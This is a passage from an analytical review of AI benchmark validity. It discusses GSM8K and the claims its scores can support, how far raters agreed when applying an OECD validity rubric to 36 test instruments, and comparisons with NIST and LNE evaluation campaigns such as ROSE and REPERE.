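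Researchers have also looked for evidence by changing the problems and seeing which changes cause mistakes. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and fills them with different names and numbers. Accuracy fell, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) retested 20 models and found a significant drop in only eight. It also found that some of the drop came from larger numbers in the altered problems, and it argues that arithmetic mistakes shouldn't count as reasoning errors. More test results can't settle that last point, because it depends on how mathematical reasoning is defined (the systematised concept).

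Adding irrelevant information is a better test of whether a model understands which numbers matter. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), adding a filler clause that contained numbers lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points. Irrelevant clauses written to sound like part of the story lowered it by up to twice as much. A filler clause without digits had no detectable effect, so the mistakes seem to have come from the extra numbers rather than the extra text. This counts against the claim for the models tested, at least if the definition includes ignoring irrelevant facts.

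*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when the researchers added distracting context, and the stronger models mostly performed well despite changes in format and wording. One model's results therefore don't reliably predict another's, and results from 2024 are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

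People easily overlook some of the missing evidence because they fill it in from their experience of children. A pupil who solves word problems can usually do other mathematics at about the same level, so a teacher can infer a lot from a short test. For AI systems, someone has to establish that connection separately. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for a map of such connections between constructs and what people can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation still lacks an explicit one.

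#### "The model reasons"

GSM8K is very weak evidence for this claim, because it contains no legal arguments, scientific explanations or logic puzzles. Bean and colleagues judged it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics, but wanted more clarity when people interpret its scores as "logical reasoning". They also suggested rating how much each problem depends on reading comprehension and how much on logic, since Cobbe and colleagues had said that both make the problems difficult.

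Salaudeen and colleagues consider a similar case, GPQA, which has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To support a claim about general reasoning, they would compare GPQA scores with results on law-school-style logic questions, mathematical proofs and philosophical arguments. They would also use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which scores rise and fall together, to separate reasoning from memory. The same approach would suit GSM8K, but most of the support for the claim would come from the other tests.

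A model may reason well even if its GSM8K score isn't enough evidence that it does. It is a mistake to act as if the score were enough, for instance by replacing staff whose work involves very different kinds of judgement.

### Does validity belong to the test or the claim?

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues rejected the claim-based view in 2004. They argued that a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, meaning that differences in the construct cause differences in the scores. How people use the scores is then separate from the test's validity. A thermometer measures temperature even if a doctor draws the wrong conclusion from the reading.

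Borsboom's definition is attractive because it doesn't count other people's mistakes against a test. It works less well for GSM8K, because "mathematical reasoning" has no agreed meaning, as "temperature" does, and a test can't be valid in his sense until someone has chosen one. Salaudeen and colleagues reject the definition on more practical grounds, because it leaves out the decisions that people base on AI test scores.

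The rubric's facets fall somewhere between these positions. Raters judge coverage and specificity against what a test is "meant to measure", which in practice is one claim, usually the makers' own. GSM8K, for example, would need different coverage ratings for different purposes. A rater could reasonably call it REPRESENTATIVE as a measure of skill at grade-school word problems, but the same 1,000 problems are BIASED towards arithmetic as a measure of mathematical reasoning. Specificity changes too, since reading comprehension is part of solving a word problem but arguably a separate skill from mathematical reasoning.

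In the rubric's defence, people often need to compare tests before they have a claim in mind. Someone looking for gaps among thousands of benchmarks can't separately investigate every conclusion people might draw from each one. Salaudeen and colleagues graded GPQA on five forms of validity for each of three claims, which makes 15 grades for one benchmark. They call the grades ("reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient") subjective, so their approach needs raters too. They also consider it impractical to build a new evaluation for every claim.

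The claim-based view is a more convincing account of validity, but users can still use a catalogue of facet values to make a shortlist, then check it against a specific claim. The catalogue would work better if raters recorded the claim beside each value, for example "REPRESENTATIVE of grade-school word problems in English", so that users could tell when a rating didn't apply to their claim.

### Describing tests without grading them

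Two frameworks from 2025 avoid the dispute by not judging quality. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* annotated more than 125 papers and sorted them into six broad approaches, including benchmarking, safety testing and studies of real-world impact. It records, for instance, whether a study reports only observed scores or tries to model an underlying construct, and whether the tasks come from real use or from a designer. GSM8K, a fixed set of designed tasks with objectively correct answers, would go under benchmarking. The survey deliberately omits the rubric's validity and consistency facets because they matter for every approach and so don't tell the approaches apart.

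*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* describes individual evaluations in more detail. For GSM8K, a description would include the exact model version, its settings, any calculator it could use, the prompt wording and the scoring method. It would also list what testers want to measure, such as correctness, separately from the metric, such as an exact match with the answer key, so that readers can ask whether the metric suits the aim. The hope is to build a searchable repository where a researcher could, for example, look up all the ways testers have dealt with data contamination.

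## How four raters applied the facets and how far they agreed

A facet value such as REPRESENTATIVE is useful in a catalogue only if another rater reading the same documents would probably choose it too. Cohn and colleagues tested this as they worked by giving the same instruments to several raters and counting how often they chose the same value.

### The rating protocol

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo coordinated the work. After interviews, they recruited four raters, all undergraduate or graduate students in AI-related subjects and co-authors of the 2022 paper. The coordinators chose the tests themselves. They looked for ones that were popular, still in use and spread over many kinds of task, and on which good results would suggest a notable change in what AI can do. For variety, they also tried to pick tests they expected to get different facet values. Most of the chosen tests are famous and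 raters can find plenty to read about them, so they might agree less on obscure ones.

For each instrument, the coordinators supplied its name, its main sources and a short note of what it measures. The raters filled in some other general information, chose a value for each of the 18 facets and recorded how many hours they had spent. They worked through four batches:

1. Two instruments, the Winograd Schema Challenge and the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark made of video games. The coordinators had already used both while writing the facets. All four raters rated them and got feedback on their choices before going further.
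2. Eleven instruments, including ImageNet and the RoboCup football league. All four raters rated these too.
3. Ten instruments, including SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset. Only two raters rated each one. The coordinators mixed the pairs so that every rater had five instruments and shared at least one with each of the others.
4. Thirteen more for the OECD chapter, including StarCraft II and the ROSE weeding challenge, again with two raters each.

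The coordinators went from four raters to two to save effort, after deciding that ratings of the first 13 instruments were consistent enough. But when two raters disagree, there is no majority to show which rating is the outlier. The raters also reviewed their earlier ratings whenever the rubric changed.

The raters first worked separately and took questions only to the coordinators. The coordinators later let them exchange opinions to find misunderstandings, but didn't ask them to reach a consensus. A few ratings changed as a result. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modernizing Ground Truth* that when researchers discuss disagreements until everyone agrees, they can remove real ambiguity from their data. This protocol largely avoided that problem, and the disagreements that remained are informative.

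But the published agreement figures are based on the ratings after discussion. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, requires coders to work independently, without communicating about the task, for their agreement to show that others could repeat the coding. The published figures are therefore probably higher than two strangers with the rubric would achieve, though perhaps only slightly, since few ratings changed.

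### Unanimous agreement on each facet

The table gives the number of instruments, out of the first 23, on which all the raters chose the same value. For the first two batches, it also shows how often at least three of the four raters agreed.

| Validity facet | Number of options | Unanimous, all 23 | All four agreed, of 13 | At least three of four agreed, of 13 | Both agreed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
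| Purpose | 3 | 22 | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Reference | 2 | 18 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Realism | 4 | 18 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Coverage | 2 | 13 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Specificity | 2 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Capability | 2 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

Of the 18 facets, the raters were unanimous least often on capability, followed by adjustability and ambition, with 11 of the 23 instruments each. They agreed most often on judgeability, containedness, objectivity and progression, with 22 instruments each. Across the rubric's three groups, they were unanimous in 67% of cases on the validity facets, 73% on the consistency facets and 80% on the fairness facets, so they evidently found it harder to say what a test measures than how it works.

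The raters were unanimous more often on realism, which has four options, than on coverage, which has only two. A likely reason is that REALISTIC received about 80% of the realism ratings, so the raters rarely used the other three options. Cohn and colleagues expected that having more options would increase disagreement to some extent, but they found little such effect.

The pattern was much the same with 36 instruments. The raters still disagreed most on capability, coverage, specificity, adjustability and ambition. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo report disagreement on between a third and a half of the instruments for these facets. That is an improvement for capability, where the raters had disagreed on 14 of the first 23. A rate of no more than a half implies that they disagreed on at most about four of the 13 new instruments, unless they also changed some earlier ratings.

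The raters may have become better at using the rubric. The new instruments may also have been easier to rate, since many set narrow tasks, such as proving theorems or locating an object in an image. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo observed that raters found it easier to see what a test was for when it measured performance on a narrow task.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Counts of unanimous agreement don't distinguish a single dissenter from four raters who are all over the place. The slides that Cohn and colleagues presented in July 2022 give every rater's choices for one instrument, the pronoun puzzles of the Winograd Schema Challenge. The four raters chose these values on the validity facets:

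| Facet | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | RESEARCH | RESEARCH | RESEARCH | RESEARCH | 6 of 6 |
| Reference | ABSOLUTE | ABSOLUTE | ABSOLUTE | ABSOLUTE | 6 of 6 |
| Capability | CAPABILITY | CAPABILITY | TASK-PERFORMANCE | CAPABILITY | 3 of 6 |
| Coverage | BIASED | BIASED | BIASED | REPRESENTATIVE | 3 of 6 |
| Specificity | CONTAMINATED | CONTAMINATED | SPECIFIC | CONTAMINATED | 3 of 6 |
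| Realism | REALISTIC | TOY | REAL-LIFE | REALISTIC | 1 of 6 |

Four raters make six pairs. If three raters agree and the fourth differs, three of the six pairs agree. On realism, only raters 1 and 4 agreed, which is one pair in six.

Rater 3 saw the challenge as a task in its own right and so called the results SPECIFIC. The other raters thought it measured a capability, presumably common-sense reasoning, and called the results CONTAMINATED. Each combination makes sense. The raters probably disagreed only about what the challenge is meant to measure, which led them to differ on two facets.

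The raters were unanimous on 11 of the 18 facets. Four of the seven splits were on validity facets. Inexperience is unlikely to explain these splits, because the challenge was one of the two instruments the raters practiced on. By the time of the presentation, they had received feedback on it, gone back over it when the rubric changed, and been able to discuss it with each other.

### How much agreement chance would produce

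Anyone can use the published counts to apply the same pair-counting to the whole sample. On a facet with two options, if fewer than three of the four raters chose the same option for an instrument, they must have split two to two, so two of the six pairs of raters agree. The table gives the average share of agreeing pairs, weighting each instrument equally, and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient.

| Facet | Agreeing pairs, 13 instruments with four raters | Agreeing pairs, 10 instruments with two raters | Brennan–Prediger, all 23 |
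|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 96% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Realism | 86% | 80% | 0.78 |
| Reference | 83% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Coverage | 76% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Specificity | 73% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Capability | 64% | 40% | 0.07 |

The rates of unanimous agreement were similar in the four-rater and two-rater batches, and Cohn and colleagues thought that agreement in the two largely coincided. But two people are much more likely than four to agree by chance, so similar rates are a worse result for the two-rater batch. If raters tossed coins to decide whether a test was SPECIFIC or CONTAMINATED, two of them would agree half the time and four of them only one time in eight. The four raters agreed on specificity for seven of 13 instruments, where coin tosses would give fewer than two. The pairs agreed on five of ten, which is what coin tosses would give.

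Ten instruments are too few to show that the raters really did worse in the third batch. Half of the ten were language datasets, which tend to be hard to rate for specificity. Even so, the third batch does not support the decision to use only two raters on the hardest facets.

Three-to-one majorities are also weaker evidence of agreement than they look. If each rater had tossed a coin, we would expect a majority of at least three to one on about eight of the 13 instruments. The raters reached that majority on nine instruments for capability and, more encouragingly, on 12 for coverage.

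The Brennan–Prediger coefficient can overstate agreement when raters use one value much more than the others. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that Cohen's kappa gives low results despite high agreement once one outcome accounts for more than about 60% of cases, and recommends a different coefficient in that situation. About three quarters of the coverage ratings were REPRESENTATIVE. Basing chance agreement on that share raises it from 0.50 to about 0.63 and lowers the coefficient for coverage from 0.38 to about 0.17. The same adjustment lowers the coefficient for realism from 0.78 to roughly 0.5. It barely changes the coefficient for capability, because the raters used that facet's two values about equally often.

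### Near-perfect agreement on purpose

Purpose seems to be the great success, with agreement on 22 of 23 instruments. A simplified illustration shows why that figure is hard to interpret. Imagine two raters who both rate all 23 instruments. The first always chooses RESEARCH. The second chooses RESEARCH 22 times and OTHER once. The two coefficients are then:

observed agreement = 22/23 ≈ 0.96

chance agreement for Cohen's kappa = (23/23 × 22/23) + (0/23 × 1/23) = 22/23 ≈ 0.96

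Cohen's kappa = (22/23 − 22/23) / (1 − 22/23) = 0

Brennan–Prediger = (22/23 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.93

Both values come from the same ratings. Cohen's kappa is 0 because the first rater would have matched the second 22 times without reading anything. The Brennan–Prediger value is high because raters choosing among three options at random, with equal odds, would match only a third of the time.

Kappa is also unstable here, because changing one rating can move it a long way. If the first rater had chosen OTHER for the same instrument as the second, agreement would be perfect and kappa would rise from 0 to 1. If the first rater had chosen OTHER for a different instrument, the two raters would still agree on 21 of 23, but kappa would be about −0.05. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives a similar example with 100 cases, in which two raters agree on 90 and kappa is also −0.05.

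This also happens in real coding projects. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes four sets of texts in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The human coders agreed more than 85% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.45. Each set had only 100 texts, so changing one label could shift alpha a lot.

Switching to a coefficient for several raters doesn't necessarily help. *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that the problem affects all kappa-like measures, and recommends checking each category's contribution separately. For purpose, all four raters chose RESEARCH for 22 of the 23 instruments and split three to one on the other. They clearly agree on well-known research benchmarks, but whether they could reliably recognise a CONFORMITY test is unknown, because they had almost no chance to try. Rating a sample that included ten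 certification tests would answer that question better than computing another coefficient.

### Why the raters disagreed

Cohn and colleagues give several causes of disagreement, which call for different remedies.

Some values are so similar that raters had trouble telling them apart, such as REALISTIC and REAL-LIFE. Sharper definitions and more worked examples would probably help, and the coordinators clarified several descriptions between batches.

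Thin documentation is harder for raters to fix. They often had to search the research literature to judge coverage and specificity because the test's own specification wasn't enough. For example, the Arcade Learning Environment was supposed to evaluate "general, domain-independent AI technology" through a variety of video games, but according to the 2022 paper, it is unclear what it measures more specifically. Raters can't judge whether the games are a representative sample unless they know what the games are meant to represent.

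Popular tests can have the opposite problem, because raters find many sources that contradict each other. The rubric could specify which source raters should use, such as the test's original paper. Raters would then agree more often, though their ratings might reflect little of how people use the test now.

Some facets also leave more room for personal interpretation. For example, a language-understanding benchmark could have the short-term goal of beating the best current score or the long-term goal of measuring a broad ability. Cohn and colleagues suggest that this room for interpretation explains much of the disagreement on capability, ambition and adjustability.

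Raters who disagree on capability will often disagree on specificity too, because the rubric steers those who choose TASK-PERFORMANCE towards SPECIFIC. This probably happened with the Winograd challenge. The coordinators could have dealt with this by settling the capability value first and then asking everyone to judge specificity against the same stated aim. Agreement on specificity would then show whether raters can detect irrelevant skills, separately from whether they understand the makers' intentions in the same way.

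Caban found a comparable divide between factual and interpretive questions in a survey of 55 papers on testing AI agents. Caban and three language models coded each paper independently. Their alpha was 0.83 when they recorded which agreement coefficient a paper reported, if any, but only 0.54 when they judged whether that coefficient suited the study's design. Most of the high-agreement facets in the OECD-commissioned rubric are also factual, such as whether a computer or a person does the scoring.

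### Is the coding "relatively" reliable?

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo conclude that raters can code the facets "relatively reliably". The wording in the 2022 slides is "fairly reliably", with a note that some disagreements remained. These descriptions are reasonable for the rubric as a whole, since the raters were unanimous in 73% of cases across all 18 facets and the first 23 instruments.

It is much too favourable for capability, coverage and specificity. Even after training and discussion, raters disagreed on these facets for a third to a half of the instruments. All three Brennan–Prediger values are well below 0.67, the minimum Caban sets for alpha in exploratory work. The average over the six validity facets is 0.53, almost the same as in Bean, Kearns and colleagues' later review of benchmark papers, but the values for individual facets range from 0.07 to 0.97.

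These are also the facets that matter most to someone deciding whether to trust a score. A developer learns much more from knowing whether a famous benchmark's questions are a fair sample, and whether some other skill affects the results, than from knowing that the benchmark is for research. Yet a second pair of raters could easily have reached different conclusions about the sample and the other skill.

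The disagreements matter less when people count values across many instruments. Cohn and colleagues gave each vote equal weight within an instrument, so the Winograd challenge added 0.75 to the total for CONTAMINATED and 0.25 to the total for SPECIFIC. Random mistakes by the raters will partly cancel out in these totals, but the totals will still be skewed if the raters as a group are stricter or more lenient than other people would be.

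Results can depend heavily on how strict the rater is. In Caban's survey, the share of papers judged to have misused agreement statistics ranged from 61% to 84% from one rater to another, so Caban reported the range along with his own figure of 80%. Reporting the range would also help readers of the OECD chapter, which reports about 27% of instruments as BIASED without showing how much that share varied between raters.

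### Agreement on a wrong answer

Even complete agreement on coverage or specificity wouldn't show that the ratings were correct. Thomas and colleagues give the example of classroom observers who might agree perfectly on how engaged pupils are because they all count raised hands. They would all miss the pupils who are listening quietly. Raters of AI tests could make a similar mistake, for instance by calling a benchmark REPRESENTATIVE whenever it has many questions.

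The four raters were especially likely to share assumptions. All were students of AI, and the people who wrote the rubric had given them feedback on the same two practice instruments. Such training is good practice and usually raises agreement, but may do so partly because raters learn their trainers' opinions. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend reporting raters' backgrounds, and consider agreement on a difficult judgement more impressive when it comes from people with different perspectives. A group rating a medical benchmark, for example, might add a doctor and a patient.

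*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) shows how much the choice of human raters can matter. It compared one AI judge with two panels of human annotators who had rated the same items. Both panels were internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, yet the judge appeared strongly validated against one and uncorrelated with the other. The reliability figures didn't reveal this discrepancy, and they couldn't show which panel was right, if either was. No second, independent group has rated the OECD sample yet, so it isn't known whether their values would match the students'.

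Raters could make their ratings easier to check by quoting the passage that each one rests on. Caban required the language models in his survey to do this, then had a program search the papers for the quotations. For three of the coding questions, the program could not find 8–10% of the quotations. Readers can see whether a genuine quotation supports a rating, though it doesn't prove that the rating is correct.

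## How evaluation campaigns differ from benchmarks

The raters disagreed about capability, coverage and specificity too often for any single rating to be reliable. Totals across all 36 instruments are more useful because they show roughly how researchers were testing AI in the early 2020s. They are also a baseline for judging evaluation campaigns, which national metrology institutes have run since at least the 1990s.

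### Ratings of the 36 instruments

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo put together a mixed sample of 20 competitions, 12 benchmarks and 10 datasets, with some instruments in two of these categories. Twelve of the instruments test reasoning, 11 language, seven robotics, six video games and five vision, again with some overlap. Only one tests social and emotional skills. On the validity facets, the raters' choices were:

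| Validity facet | Ratings of the 36 instruments |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Nearly all RESEARCH |
| Reference | Mostly ABSOLUTE |
| Capability | Split about evenly between CAPABILITY and TASK-PERFORMANCE |
| Coverage | About 27% BIASED, the rest REPRESENTATIVE |
| Specificity | About one-third CONTAMINATED, the rest SPECIFIC |
| Realism | About 80% REALISTIC |

The coordinators' preference for popular instruments probably explains why nearly everything was classified as RESEARCH. They judged popularity partly by citations, and researchers have little reason to cite a certification test.

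If each of the 36 instruments counts equally, the 27% of coverage votes that were BIASED amount to nearly ten instruments' worth. ImageNet and LibriSpeech, the only two instruments that every rater called BIASED, account for about a fifth of those votes. The rest went to instruments that at least one rater considered REPRESENTATIVE, so most of the 27% comes from instruments on which raters disagreed.

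The CONTAMINATED votes were concentrated in language tests. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo single out eight: the Winograd Schema Challenge, GLUE, SuperGLUE, PIQA, SocialIQA, SQuAD 2.0, WikiQA and SWAG. A third of 36 is 12, so these eight would make up two-thirds of the total if every rater had called them all CONTAMINATED. The raters weren't unanimous, but the overall share still depends on how many language tests the coordinators included. With more theorem-proving contests and fewer reading tests, the sample would probably have looked better on specificity.

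Raters were also much more likely to choose CONTAMINATED for an instrument they had rated CAPABILITY. CAPABILITY is a preferred value in the rubric and CONTAMINATED is not, so a designer who follows the rubric's advice on one facet may do worse on another. Unclear aims may explain some of these ratings, but broad abilities may also be harder to isolate than narrow tasks.

The sample of 36 instruments did well on most of the consistency facets. Most of the instruments gave stable results and were scored by computer, and outside factors rarely interfered. The main exceptions were robotics tests such as RoboCup and RoboCup@Home, a contest for household robots. Their conditions were often closer to real life, but people often had to judge them and outside factors could affect the outcome. There seemed to be a trade-off between realism and consistency even within the sample, before any comparison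 with campaigns.

### How NIST and LNE build a campaign

The campaigns in the comparison come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE). Avrin's earlier OECD chapter on LNE's methods, *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities*, reports that LNE has carried out more than 950 evaluations of AI systems since 2008. An evaluation here is a single test. A campaign may compare many products at one time, follow products as they develop, or do both.

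In *Artificial intelligence evaluation*, Avrin (2023) defines a benchmarking campaign as a comparison of systems for a specific task "at a given time and place". A benchmark is usually a set of files that anyone can download and run years later. An institute running a campaign also has to find participants, arrange the conditions and run the test.

An evaluation campaign starts with a sponsor, such as a public body that wants robots to replace weedkiller. The sponsor pays for it and decides which tasks matter. The institute then checks whether a sound test is feasible. Avrin says it should ask whether the criteria can be objective, whether it can collect the data and share it with participants, and whether the systems are similar enough to compare. It also looks at what existing products can do and what they cost to use.

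Next, the institute writes an evaluation plan that specifies the tasks, the properties to measure, the metrics, the test data or test site, and the scoring software. Scoring usually means comparing a system's output with a reference answer. Human experts supply the reference for a translation or a photograph, while measuring instruments might supply it for a robot's path. In practice, several people annotate each piece of data so that the institute can check how closely they agree.

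The institute then holds a dry run to try out different metrics and test conditions before fixing the protocol. NIST slides on detecting events in surveillance video outline much the same sequence of programme requirements, plan, dry run and formal evaluation. The official rounds may continue for several years. Developers improve their systems between rounds, and the sponsor finds out whether its money is producing progress.

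Avrin wants each round of an evaluation campaign to use similar test sites and data, so that improvements show up in the scores, but also wants the plan to adapt as the systems get better. These goals can conflict. If the third round is harder than the second, a system that scores 70% in both has probably improved, but someone who sees only the scores would conclude that it hasn't.

#### Fair conditions for every participant

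The institute puts much of its effort into treating participants alike. One robot should not work in rain while another gets sunshine, so the institute sets limits on the conditions and decides what to do if the weather goes outside them. Participants must not know the test data or the test site in advance. The institute should describe both publicly when it reports the results, and release any datasets, so that others can repeat the experiment. Avrin also wants a trusted third party with no conflict of interest to run the tests.

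These rules reduce the variation between participants, but they can't make an outdoor test exactly repeatable. Avrin describes LNE's good practices as mainly the result of seeking "a compromise between realism and reproducibility", and ranks three kinds of test environment on these and other qualities:

| Quality | Physical test site | Simulator | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Best | Worst | Middle |
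| Reproducibility | Worst | Joint best | Joint best |
| Range of scenarios covered | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Cost of each test | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Staying up to date | Best | Middle | Worst |

The rankings are Avrin's judgements, not measurements, and they won't hold everywhere. A dataset of real emergency calls could be more realistic than a mock emergency at a test site. But the rankings explain why an institute might use more than one environment. It could run thousands of rare situations in a simulator and then check a few ordinary ones in a field.

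#### Testing the parts and the whole

LNE also tests a robot's components separately from the whole machine, because a poor overall result doesn't show which component caused it. Testing the whole machine is still necessary because components that work well separately may not work well together.

The ROSE Challenge, LNE's campaign for weeding robots, shows why both kinds of test are useful. Its evaluators tested how well the robots recognised crops and weeds and carried out the weeding action, and how well the complete robot did the job. Across ROSE and other campaigns, Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro report success rates of 60–90% for agricultural robots picking out objects in camera images and 80–100% for robots driving over roads, fields and floors. For weeding, the range in ROSE was 20–80%, so anyone who had seen only the driving results would have been far too optimistic about the weeding.

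### Eight campaigns compared with the 36 instruments

Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro used the rubric's 18 facets to describe eight NIST and LNE campaigns, then compared the frequencies with those for the 36 instruments. The two groups looked similar on five of the six validity facets (purpose, capability, reference, coverage and specificity). Most of the campaigns had the preferred values for reference, coverage and specificity, but too few measured a CAPABILITY.

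Realism was the exception. The campaigns were more often REAL-LIFE than REALISTIC, whereas about 80% of the ratings for the 36 instruments were REALISTIC.

The campaigns did worse than the benchmarks on consistency. Their scoring was less often AUTOMATED, their reproducibility was less often EXACT, and they were less often RELIABLE. Messina and colleagues found no clear difference on the fairness facets.

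They suggest that the campaigns were less consistent because they were one-time evaluations that the institutes fitted to a particular sponsor's needs, while benchmarks have a more general focus. This is plausible for some campaigns, but it doesn't fit NIST's long series so well. NIST evaluated speaker recognition from 1996 to 2021 and has run its TRECVID video evaluations since 2001.

Realism probably explains at least as much. Nobody can reproduce last year's weather, so a test in a real field can't be EXACT. It may also be less RELIABLE, because wet soil or taller crops could change a robot's score from one week to the next. If so, organisers could make such a campaign as consistent as a benchmark only by moving it indoors, which would make it less realistic. But some inconsistency has other causes, such as too few test runs or vague instructions to judges, which an institute can fix while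 still testing in the field.

As with coverage and specificity, the values don't show degree. A field trial whose results vary slightly from day to day and one whose results vary wildly could both be rated NON-RELIABLE.

### Older campaigns in more detail

Messina and colleagues also describe individual campaigns, which help explain what the facet values mean in practice. The campaigns' results are historical and do not show what AI systems can do now.

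#### ROSE: robots in a real field

The evaluators in ROSE, which ended in 2022, measured how many weeds remained and how many crops each robot had damaged. The robots were slow, and their performance depended on the weather and the crops' growth stage.

Sowing the weeds by hand gave the organisers some control over the difficulty of each plot, but the weeds might not be the ones a farmer would find there, or grow in the same places. Sowing by hand was a sensible compromise for comparing robots. A farmer deciding whether to buy one would care more about the wide range of results than the average, and would want to know which soils and weather had caused the failures.

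#### REPERE: well-lit faces on television

REPERE, which LNE ran from 2010 to 2014, tested systems that identify people in television programmes. Systems recognised faces with a success rate above 99%, and in some conditions algorithms did better than people. However, the video was high quality, with excellent lighting and well-composed shots of the people on screen.

REPERE used real footage, but this made the test realistic for one purpose only. A broadcaster that wants to index its archive by presenter could fairly call it highly realistic. For a company that wants to recognise faces at a badly lit entrance, the same footage is a biased sample, and the result of over 99% would be very misleading.

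#### Machine translation: 35% or over 70%

The translation campaigns show how much results can depend on the metric. NIST ran its series from 2001 to 2015, and LNE tested translation in the QUAERO and TRAD projects between 2009 and 2014. Messina and colleagues report a success rate of about 35% with automatic scoring and above 70% with human evaluation. The automatic metric compared each output with a single correct translation, so systems lost marks for equally good translations that were worded differently.

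The gap between the two percentages shows that a preferred value on a consistency facet can reduce validity. It doesn't show that half of the good translations were marked wrong, because the two percentages measure different things. Automatic scoring gives the same result every time, but in this case it also partly tested whether a system happened to choose the same words as one translator. Human judges could recognise a good paraphrase, but NIST considered them expensive, slow, subjective and hard to standardise.

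NIST responded with MetricsMaTr, a campaign that evaluated the metrics instead of the translation systems. Nobody had shown that the metrics could predict how useful a translation would be in real applications, or that they were meaningful for target languages other than English. MetricsMaTr tested how closely automatic scores correlated with human assessments across several languages and kinds of text. In Messick's terms, NIST was collecting evidence for the interpretation of a score. But this evidence depends on the quality of the human judgements, so even a high correlation wouldn't prove that a translation was useful.

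#### Topic Detection and Tracking: vague concepts

In Topic Detection and Tracking, another NIST campaign, systems had to find new topics in news reports and follow them from one report to the next. They detected topics with a success rate of 70–95% in written news but only 30–70% in audio broadcasts. Their success rate for tracking was about 60% in text and 70% in audio.

According to Messina and colleagues, the campaign suffered from vague definitions of its central concepts and from goals that ignored the state of the art, and it ended after only three iterations. They also list it as running from 1997 to 2004, so it did not end as suddenly as three iterations might suggest. With a vague definition of "topic", for example, it could be unclear whether a trial over badly built houses belongs to the same topic as the earthquake that destroyed them. If annotators can't settle such cases, a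 system's score partly reflects whether it shares their habits.

In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the problem lies in the systematised concept. A dry run can reveal that annotators disagree, but more test data or better scoring software won't resolve the disagreement. An institute's experience of measurement does little to prevent this problem, because it arises before measurement starts.

#### Assembly boards: whose skill is it?

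Success on NIST's assembly task boards, where robots insert pegs, mesh gears, thread nuts and handle loose cables, may partly reflect how well teams prepared for those particular tasks. Many teams seem to have carefully programmed the movements in advance, and they had more success than teams that didn't. Messina and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fully autonomous robots would succeed less than 20% of the time on the first board and less than 10% on the second and third.

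The programmers' skill is part of what the boards should measure if the aim is to test how well a team can set up a robot for a known job, but it contaminates the results if the aim is to test the robot's own ability. A factory that makes the same part for ten years might care only about how well a team can set up the robot, while one that changes its products every week needs to know what the robot itself can do.

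### Weaknesses of the comparison

Eight campaigns are very few for comparing frequencies, since each one is 12.5% of the total. If half of all NIST and LNE campaigns were BIASED, nearly twice the share among the 36 instruments, a random draw of eight would still contain two or fewer about 14% of the time, and the groups would then look alike. The similarity on five validity facets is therefore weak evidence that campaigns and benchmarks have the same strengths and flaws.

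The difference in realism is harder to attribute to chance. About 80% of the ratings for the 36 instruments were REALISTIC, so at most about 20% could be REAL-LIFE. If 20% of all campaigns were REAL-LIFE, a random sample of eight would include four or more REAL-LIFE campaigns only about 6% of the time.

But the eight are not a random sample. The two institutes have each carried out hundreds of evaluations and campaigns, and Messina and colleagues don't explain why they chose these eight. They say that neither group was selected by its facet values, but this is not quite right for the 36 instruments, because the coordinators had tried to include tests that they expected to get different values.

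The ratings are also hard to check. Annex 7.B of the printed chapter gives only the title of the table of each campaign's values and refers readers to an online version. The text doesn't identify the eight campaigns or their raters. The OECD captions the charts "Rater values selection", as it does for the 36 instruments, but the chapter doesn't report how closely the raters agreed. This omission matters most for coverage and specificity, where even trained raters often disagreed.

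All three authors had ties to the institutes whose campaigns they described. Avrin and Ribeiro worked at LNE, and Messina had worked at NIST. They presumably knew details that the students rating the 36 instruments had to find in published papers, so their ratings may be better informed, but they may also be more generous. They did report lower consistency for their own institutes' campaigns, which counts in their favour. The REAL-LIFE ratings are more flattering, and it would be good to apply Avrin's rule about trusted third parties to them too.

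The two groups are also not cleanly separate. Twenty of the 36 instruments are competitions, and Cohn and Hernández-Orallo list NIST and LNE among the sources they searched. Their sample includes NIST's robotic assembly competition, TREC (NIST's long-running evaluation of search technology) and ROSE, which LNE organised. If ROSE is also one of the eight campaigns, it is counted in both groups, and anyone with both sets of ratings could check whether LNE's staff and the students chose the same values for it.

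Subject matter may also explain more of the difference than the type of organiser does. Many NIST and LNE campaigns for speech and text used fixed recordings or documents and automatic metrics, much as benchmarks do. Some of the institutes' robot tests are also far from real life. One NIST navigation test has only static obstacles, and another standard tests optical systems under strictly controlled conditions. A fairer comparison would keep the subject the same, for example by comparing robotics campaigns with robotics competitions. The eight campaigns were probably more realistic and less consistent than the 36 instruments, but it isn't clear that this was because they were run as campaigns.

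### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

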